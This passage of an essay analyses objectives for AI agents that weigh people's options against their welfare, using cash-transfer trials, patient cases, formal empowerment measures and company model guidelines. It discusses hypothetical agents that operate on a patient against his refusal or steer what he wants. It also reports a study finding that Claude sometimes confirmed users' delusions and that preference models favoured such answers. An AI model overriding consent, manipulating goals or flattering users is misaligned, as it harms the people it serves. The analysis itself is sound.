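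The results from the United States are less consistent. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,000 low-income adults who received 1,000 dollars a month for three years and 2,000 who received 50 dollars a month. In the first year, the larger payments greatly reduced stress and made it easier for people to get enough food. The effect on mental health had disappeared by the second year, and the effect on food security had disappeared by the end of the study. Physical health did not improve, and the study ruled out a gain of more than 0.023 standard deviations.

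Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that the cash raised recipients' household spending by at least 300 dollars a month. OpenResearch, which organised the trial, reports that recipients had more say over things like where they lived, but that cash alone can't deal with chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the cost of housing. Miller and colleagues suggest that cash may still do more for people's overall welfare than medical programmes, because people can spend it on what they value most, but that medical programmes would do more to narrow the health gap between rich and poor.

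In a trial in Georgia that gave 654 low-income women 20,400 dollars each over two years, the benefits grew in the second year instead of fading. WashU's *Guaranteed income improves food security for Black households in Georgia, study finds* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the recipients had a reasonably secure supply of food, compared with 14 per cent of similar women who got nothing.

Henwood, in *Getting $750 a Month Didn't End Homelessness*, describes a trial in which 103 homeless Californians received 750 dollars a month for a year. Nearly half had found housing by the end, but so had almost as many of those who got no money. Recipients spent 5 per cent of it on alcohol, cigarettes and illegal drugs. One kept a car running so that he could get to work and sleep in it, another sent money to ageing parents, and another gave to charity. (In an earlier Canadian trial with 50 participants,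 a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars reduced the time people spent homeless by 99 days over a year.)

Money only gives people options that someone is willing to sell. It buys food nearly everywhere, which may be why food security improves so often. It can't buy a flat that nobody will let for 750 dollars a month, or a cure for diabetes. An agent that measured options properly would notice this and look for a landlord or a clinic instead, so the disappointing trials are stronger evidence against giving cash than against maximising options. The psychotherapy trial is a similar warning for defenders of welfare. Maximising options is harder to defend for people who couldn't make use of a flat, a clinic or money.

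### People who can barely act

A man in the last hours of his life may be in pain and unable to speak or move. A nurse could give him morphine, but his empowerment is 0 with or without it, because nothing he does affects what happens.

Individual power gives the same answer. Suppose that the only two possible goals are to be in pain and to be free of pain. Without morphine, his capabilities for attaining them are 1 and 0. With it, they are 0 and 1. Either way,

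$$I=\log_2(1^\zeta+0^\zeta)=0.$$

The two situations score the same because the measure treats all goals alike. An agent that maximised this measure would have no reason to relieve his pain, since doing so would give him no new options.

A designer could fix this by taking "being in pain" off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to some goal, but a goal that the man attains whether or not he is in pain would meet this requirement. The sum would then rise from 1 to 2 when the pain stopped, so relief would be worth one bit. This works only because the designer has decided that nobody wants pain for its own sake, which is a very safe judgement but still one about welfare.

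The objective does better for patients who can still press a button. A morphine pump gives such a patient an option, so the agent has a reason to provide one. But the agent may also have a reason to discourage her from using the pump if the drug would make her too drowsy to choose her visitors or music.

Giving extra weight to the weakest does not help people whose power can't rise. To see why, return to the 8 units and let $r$ be the number of bits that the neighbour in the wheelchair gains from each unit. With $\xi=2$, the robot gives her

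$$n=\frac{16+\log_2 r}{2+2r}$$

units, or none if this is negative.

| Bits she gains from each unit | Units she receives, out of 8 | Her power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As it becomes harder to empower her, the robot first gives her more and then less. If she gains less than about 1/65,000 of a bit from each unit, the robot gives her nothing. Her term in the sum is then at its highest possible value, which ought to signal an emergency, but it doesn't affect which action is best because no action can lower it. Raising $\xi$ would not help someone who gains nothing at all.

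This is a strange result for a rule meant to favour the powerless. Under Singer's principle, the nurse should give the morphine, because pain is bad and relieving it requires little sacrifice. Goodin's principle supports the same conclusion, because the dying man's interests depend entirely on what other people do.

### Counting future power

The most obvious reply is that babies grow up, which O'Neill described as children's main remedy for their powerlessness. An agent that looks 20 years ahead therefore has strong reasons to feed, vaccinate and talk to a baby, even though she can do almost nothing now.

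An agent that protected a child's future power would do much of what parents do, but it would have no reason to prevent suffering that has no lasting effect. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies barely felt pain or wouldn't remember it. Doctors later found that proper anaesthesia also helped babies recover, which would have given an option-maximising agent a reason to use it. Most people would think the practice wrong even without that finding. The finding also wouldn't give the agent a reason to relieve the pain of a baby with a fatal illness, who has no future power to protect.

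People with dementia and people who are dying have little future power either, but most of them were once able to act. A woman of 50 can write down how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes unable to speak, including that she wants morphine for pain. If agents ignored such instructions, everyone who is still well would lose the option of arranging their future care. An agent that protects people's options therefore has a reason to promise to follow these instructions, and if the promise binds it, the woman will get the morphine she asked for.

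This is the best answer a defender of options can give, because it doesn't require the agent to judge what is good for her. It doesn't work for people who left no instructions, or whose disabilities have always been too severe for them to give any. For them, the agent would need some view of what makes a day good or bad.

### Empowering guardians

A mother usually knows what her baby needs, so an agent might help the baby by giving the mother more options. The best evidence for this comes from another GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, which paid 1,000 dollars to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected records of over 100,000 births from 653 villages for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* and found that the cash reduced deaths before age one by 48 per cent and before age five by 45 per cent.

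Nobody told the mothers how to use the money. Hospital births rose by 45 per cent, and women in the last months of pregnancy or the first months after birth worked about 24 hours a week less. The effect on deaths faded quickly when the money arrived more than three months before or after the birth. Child survival improved most in the households that gained least in consumption, which suggests that some families gave up income to protect their children's health. An agent that measured a family's options only by what the family could buy would have concluded that these households benefited least.

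Results elsewhere have been weaker. In the American trial Baby's First Years, 400 low-income mothers received $333 a month. Miller and colleagues, summarising the results available in 2024, report that the children ate more fresh produce, but they report no other improvement in the children's health. American babies are much less likely to die than Kenyan ones, so there may have been less room for improvement.

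When giving a mother more options helps her baby, it does so because most mothers love their children. An agent that counts only a guardian's options gives the same score to one who buys medicine for the baby and one who leaves the baby crying and goes on holiday. It might even favour taking the baby away from the mother, because caring for the baby takes up much of her time. To tell a good guardian from a bad one, the agent has to look at how the child is doing, as courts do when they decide what is in a child's best interests. The agent is then considering the child's welfare, even though the guardian still does most of the judging.

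### Thresholds for everyone

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that a just society brings every person up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotional attachment and play. She doesn't let gains to others make up for one person's shortfall, or an abundance of one capability make up for a lack of another. Her list includes being able to have pleasurable experiences and to avoid pain that does no good, so the dying man's morphine matters whether or not it gives him anything to choose.

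Nussbaum discusses Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, who has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. Sesha delights in music and affection but will never be able to look after herself. Nussbaum thinks society should bring Sesha as close as it can to every capability on Nussbaum's list, with a guardian acting for her where she can't act herself. For children and for some adults with profound disabilities, Nussbaum accepts that the aim should be for them to be healthy and safe, not just able to be.

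An agent that uses capability thresholds needs a precise rule for people who can't reach them. Suppose the threshold for some capability is 5, and Sesha could move from 1 to 3 with help. If the agent only counted how many people reached the threshold, it would have no reason to help her. If it added up how far people fell short, her gain would count as much as anyone else's gain of 2 below the threshold. The second rule is clearly better, although an agent following it could still pass her over when help would do more for someone else.

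Thresholds bring back welfare more openly than the other replies do, because someone has to decide that play belongs on the list and that pain matters. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists partly because they are hard to compile, a difficulty they see in London and Heidari's freedom-based account of AI ethics. But their neutral approach left the dying man without morphine, and a designer who fixes this by adding relief from pain is starting a list like Nussbaum's.

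### People who have learned to want little

Measures of welfare can also fail powerless people, because those who expect little may stop wanting more. Sen's best-known example is a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Sen thought that women there were, if anything, in worse health than men. An agent that took these answers at face value would give the widowers priority for medical care.

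Inferring what people want from their behaviour has the same flaw. If a widow never asks for a second bowl of rice, the agent may conclude that she has had enough. Individual power is a better measure because it covers every goal on the list, including those she has given up hoping for. If she couldn't get a second bowl when she wanted one, she has less power than someone who could.

Defenders of welfare can choose a theory that avoids the problem. If health is good for people whatever they think of it, the widow is badly off even if she never complains. If welfare is what she would want with full information, it depends on what she would want after a few years of good health. Hedonists find the problem harder to avoid. They can say that she is in more pain than she admits, but if she really has stopped minding, they must accept that her poor health harms her less than it harms the widower.

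Reports of well-being can also mislead when people's lives improve. OpenResearch suggests that the relief its payments brought in the first year may have made people more aware of stress and hunger later. If so, some recipients were better off in the third year than their answers implied. OpenResearch also mentions rising food prices and the end of pandemic aid, but people who received 50 dollars faced the same changes. Unless these changes affected recipients of the larger payments more, they can't explain why the difference between the groups disappeared.

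An agent shouldn't assume that every contented person with few options has adapted to deprivation. Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives go well, and often they are right. An agent that overruled them because they had fewer options would resemble Berlin's ruler, who ignores what people want and claims to act on what they would want if they knew better. The agent could instead offer the widow free visits to a doctor for a few years and then ask her again. If she now said that she used to be ill, her first answer was a poor guide to her welfare. If her answer stayed the same, she might have been well all along, or she might still not know how good health feels.

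## Objectives that combine options with welfare

An agent that only counted options would fail the dying man who needs morphine, and one that took reports of welfare at face value would fail the widow who has stopped asking for more. A designer can try to avoid both failures by including options and welfare in the agent's objective. The four main ways of combining them can lead to four different decisions about the same person.

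### A patient who refuses an operation

Suppose a man in hospital has a tumour. His doctors recommend an operation, but he refuses it and asks to go home. He could also take tablets or join a trial of a new drug. The hospital's AI assistant can arrange his care in five ways.

The table shows his chance of getting each of these things if he wanted it. It also gives the doctors' estimate of his welfare on a scale from 0 to 10, and his individual power, calculated with $\zeta=2$ and the four things as his possible goals.

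| Plan | Operation | Tablets | Trial | Home | Welfare | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate anyway | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9 | 0 |
| Offer two treatments | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8 | 1 |
| Offer three treatments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 7.5 | 1.58 |
| Keep him in for a month with everything open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 4 | 1.75 |
| Send him home today with a nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

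If he stays for a month, he may become too ill to move, so his chance of getting home falls to 60 per cent. (The law in most countries would forbid the first three plans, because a competent adult may refuse all treatment. The example leaves out the law to show what each objective favours on its own.)

The four designs choose as follows:

- With options as a floor beneath welfare, the agent picks the plan with the highest welfare among those that leave him at least 1 bit. It offers two treatments.
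- With welfare as a floor beneath options, it picks the plan with the most bits among those that score at least 4 for welfare. It keeps him in for a month.
- With a weighted sum in which a bit is worth 2 points of welfare, it offers three treatments, which score $7.5+2\times1.58\approx10.7$.
- If it weights each goal by how likely he is to hold it, it sends him home.

Only the agent that considers his likely goals does what he asked. The other three wouldn't send him home at any setting of their floors or weights, because operating anyway gives him just as many bits and a higher welfare score, and neither measure reflects his wish to leave.

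A desire theorist would say that the doctors scored his welfare wrongly and that going home should score 9 or 10. Even then, an agent with a floor of 1 bit couldn't send him home, because he would have no choices left there.

### What the floors and the weight cost

In this example, a floor of 1 bit doesn't protect the man's option of refusing treatment, because a choice between two treatments he doesn't want meets the floor as well as a choice between treatment and going home. The designer could protect the option of refusing explicitly, as a side-constraint would, but would then have to judge which options deserve this protection.

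Heitzig and Potham mention a more elaborate floor, under which a robot helps its current user with whatever the user wants as long as people's long-term power doesn't fall. An action is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big]\;\ge\;-\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The left side measures long-term power after the action. The right side is what long-term power would be if people's combined power stayed at its present level $P(s)$ for ever.

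Suppose $\eta=1$, $\gamma_r=0.9$, and the patient is the only person affected and has a $P$ of 2. The right side is then $-0.25/0.1=-2.5$. Now suppose an operation would leave him unconscious for one step, with a $P$ of 0, and then raise his $P$ to 3 permanently. The left side is $-1-0.9\times0.125/0.1\approx-2.1$, which is higher, so the operation is permissible whether or not he consents. This floor protects the total amount of choice over time, so the robot may take away his choice today if he gets enough of it back later.

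Heitzig and Potham warn that such limits might leave a robot with no permissible action. That would happen with a patient who will lose power whatever anyone does.

With a welfare floor, the agent would get the dying man his morphine, provided that severe pain puts him below the floor. But welfare above the floor doesn't count. In the example, the agent keeps the patient in for a month instead of offering three treatments, which gains 0.16 bits but loses 3.5 points of welfare. With a floor of 5, it would offer the three treatments. The result depends heavily on where the designer sets the floor, which takes the same kind of judgement as setting Nussbaum's thresholds.

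A weighted sum avoids these sudden jumps in priority, but it needs an exchange rate between options and welfare, and a bad one can produce something like Du and colleagues' hovering copilot. A small change in this rate could also decide whether the agent needs the patient's consent, which few designers would want. The agent would operate against his will if a bit were worth less than about 0.95 points of welfare, offer him three treatments if it were worth between 0.95 and about 21 points, and keep him in hospital for a month if it were worth more.

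### Weighting goals by how likely they are

Heitzig and Potham's usual formula treats all of a person's possible goals alike. At the end of their 2026 paper, they suggest a middle ground between that approach and an assistance game, in which the robot tries to learn what the person wants. The robot would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by its current beliefs:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g p(g)\,C_h^g(s)^\zeta,$$

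where $p(g)$ is the probability that $g$ is the person's actual goal.

If every goal is equally likely, the new formula subtracts the same number of bits from every situation's score, so their ranking doesn't change. If the robot is certain of one goal, only that goal's term remains, so the robot maximises the person's chance of attaining it. Heitzig and Potham call these two extremes a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant.

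The robot can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, because it already has a model of how a person with each goal would behave. Suppose it starts by giving each of the patient's four goals a probability of 25 per cent. According to its model, a man who wants to go home asks to go home 90 per cent of the time, and a man who wants something else does so 10 per cent of the time, out of fear or tiredness. Once he asks, the probability that he wants to go home is

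$$\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1}=0.75.$$

Before he spoke, the sum inside the logarithm was 0.84 for keeping him in and 0.25 for sending him home. After he spoke, the sums were 0.52 and 0.75. The robot changes its plan when the probability passes 61 per cent.

A designer could place the robot anywhere between the two extremes by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns. Heitzig and Potham don't specify a rule for unlearning, but a simple one would move each belief a tenth of the way back towards 25 per cent every day. If the patient were still waiting to leave and said nothing more, the probability would drop from 75 to 58 per cent after four days, and the robot would again prefer to keep every treatment open. This would suit a patient whose wishes change as his illness does, but it would annoy one who had made up his mind, because he would have to repeat himself twice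 a week.

The new formula also solves the case of the dying man in pain, whose power was 0 bits with or without morphine. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that he wants relief, giving him morphine raises the sum from 0.01 to 0.99, a gain of 6.6 bits. The robot only needs to believe that people in severe pain almost always want it to stop, and doesn't need a theory of welfare.

However, learning people's goals brings back the difficulties that option-maximising objectives were supposed to avoid. Suppose the robot's model implied that only 60 per cent of patients who want to go home ask to, and that 20 per cent of those who want something else ask too. The man's request would then raise the probability that he wants to go home to just 50 per cent, and the robot would keep him in for a month. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which model is right.

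Unlike a robot that treats all goals alike, the agent may also have a reason to change what the person wants. If it scores the future by the goals he will hold at that time, it could raise its score by persuading him to want tablets, which he is sure to get.

The formula promotes welfare only in the sense of giving people what they want, so the robot sends the patient home even if he is wrong about what would be good for him.

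### Permissible treatment and real benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, combine options and welfare without adding them up. They start from the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum and describe a person's situation with three sets of possible lives:

- $Q$ contains every way of living open to her, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in.
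- $Q^*$ contains the lives in $Q$ that reach a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health and ties to other people.
- $M$ contains the best lives in $Q$ by her own informed values. A life belongs to $M$ if no other available life is better in one respect that matters to her and at least as good in all the rest.

They then state two conditions that any treatment of a person must meet to be morally permissible. The treatment must not empty $Q^*$, so she must still have some way of living above all the minimums. And for every life in $M$, it must leave her at least one life that is as good by her own values. An agent that met both conditions could still remove many options, as long as they weren't the ones she needed or cared about most.

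If going home is the patient's best life by his own informed values, operating on him or offering him only treatments breaks the second condition. Sending him home is permissible if he chose it while the operation was on offer, because London and Heidari let people live below a minimum when they are free to do otherwise. But an assistant that cancelled the operation because it was 75 per cent sure of his wishes might break the first condition, by removing his only way of staying healthy before he had decided.

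An agent can treat a person permissibly without benefiting her. Permissible treatment provides what London and Heidari call meaningful benefit if it also improves either her access to the basic capabilities or the lives that are best by her own values, without making the alternatives worse. For example, software that plans meals and tracks the shopping could help an older woman whose memory is failing to keep living independently.

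Extra options that meet neither condition count only as a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for a phone. An agent that counted options would value the speaker for the new outcomes it makes possible, whether or not they were relevant to the user's plans.

The account often fails to rank the alternatives. London and Heidari give a life several scores because they doubt that everything a person values fits on one scale. A plan that would help a woman's career but harm her family life therefore counts as neither better nor worse, and an agent would need some other rule to decide. They offer their conditions as a common vocabulary for experts in AI and ethics, and don't intend anyone to automate them at present. Their model also covers only adults who are competent to decide for themselves, so it gives little guidance about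 babies or people with advanced dementia.

Someone also has to distinguish a person's informed values from a passing preference. London and Heidari borrow the case of a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend pulls him off. They accept this kind of paternalism only under four conditions:

- The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed.
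- The man doesn't know some fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The interference costs him no more than the mistake would.

Suppose the patient refused the operation only because he wrongly believed it would take away his voice. The assistant could tell him the truth, so it would have no excuse for overriding him. London and Heidari think overriding someone is rarely justified, partly because people often misjudge one another's values.

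### Flourishing by consent

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to do more than treat people permissibly. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety research to psychology, which spent much of the twentieth century on mental illness and only later studied what makes a life go well. They argue that an assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time.

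They propose that AI systems should also actively support flourishing, which includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, good character and close relationships. What flourishing consists of varies between cultures and stages of life. They suggest that aiming for flourishing might prevent faults such as flattery, since positive psychology exercises have reduced patients' psychiatric symptoms. This is an analogy between people and software, so it is a reason to test the idea but not yet evidence that it would work.

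Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a system built to promote flourishing could easily become paternalistic, so they propose letting users choose its aim. One person might want an assistant that does exactly as she asks, while another might authorise it to hold her to her long-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition". The patient, for instance, might have told his assistant years ago to argue with him if he ever refused an operation out of fear, in which case it would be following his own instructions.

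The proposal makes the choice of objective one of the person's protected options. But many people never change a default setting, so designers would still be choosing for them. Guidance also has to continue when the person doesn't want it. A diet coach won't much help the woman who eats crisps at midnight if she can switch it off with one tap. But if she can't, it overrides what she wants tonight because of consent she gave last January.

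### What companies ask of their assistants

AI companies already give their models written guidance on autonomy and wellbeing, although none of it measures options in bits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

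In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and to support their empowerment by default. It also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants, without preaching or being paternalistic. When autonomy and flourishing conflict, Claude is mostly supposed to use judgement, but if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, it should generally favour their autonomy. Anthropic also accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude needn't teach someone to code if they ask for a piece of code and don't want to learn to write it.

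In the late-2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to give them as much freedom as is safe and practical. It settles conflicts mainly by rank, with OpenAI's fundamental rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Within these limits, the assistant should point out what looks like a mistake and then respect the user's decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that users can't switch off against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

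Anthropic's approach therefore resembles a weighted sum with unstated weights, while OpenAI's is closer to a welfare floor above which the user is free to choose. Under either approach, the assistant would probably explain the risks to the patient, check that he understood them and accept his answer. The two could differ over a lonely woman who asks her assistant to be her only friend. OpenAI has a fixed rule for her case, whereas Claude would have to judge what she would endorse on reflection. A fixed rule makes the assistant's behaviour easier to predict and check, but it doesn't allow an exception for the rare person it doesn't suit.

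Meta has made the most direct case for empowering individuals. In a July 2025 statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone an AI more capable than any human and let them direct it towards what they value. He contrasted this with putting such systems under central control to automate all valuable work, which he said would leave people living on handouts. The argument is partly about who holds power, and it would appeal to people who share Pettit's worry about depending on a kindly master.

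But the assistant that Zuckerberg described would know its user deeply and understand her goals. On Heitzig and Potham's scale, it is much closer to a pure assistant than to a purely empowering agent. The user would also depend on the company that ran it. Zuckerberg's statement includes no rule for cases where her goals are bad for her or where her assistant hinders her neighbour.

### What users' approval shows

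Companies partly rely on users' approval to judge whether an assistant serves people well. Developers commonly train a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. If approval tracked people's options or welfare, this method would promote them without anyone having to measure them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on it. The four authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models screen and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

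By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own or her actions less in line with her values. This is different from having fewer options. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as empowered within it, and a millionaire whose assistant deceives her does not. Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They counted three kinds of severe case:

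- The assistant confirms a user's delusions or gives her invented information.
- The user systematically hands over her moral judgements to it.
- The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of her life.

The first kind was the most common, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind each day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

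In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

The topic of conversation might explain part of the difference in ratings, because people may be more generous after a comforting talk about a break-up than after a failed attempt to fix a program. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. On a desire theory of welfare, fulfilling that wish makes a person better off in that respect. But people don't always enjoy giving up control. Most of the programmers in Ellis and colleagues' trial preferred the assistant that left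 more of the decisions to them.

Still, some users later regretted deferring. In a group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many soon wished they hadn't, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them, so they had no reason to complain. An agent trained on approval would learn nothing from their cases, even where they had lost money or a relationship because of the belief.

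A thumbs-up therefore seems to be weak evidence that the help improved either the person's welfare or her options. She usually gives it before she knows how things turned out, so it can't show whether she would endorse the help on reflection, as Anthropic's constitution requires. A developer would learn more about her welfare by asking a week later, after she had sent the message and received a reply. To learn about her options, the developer would have to check whether she could still write such a message herself.
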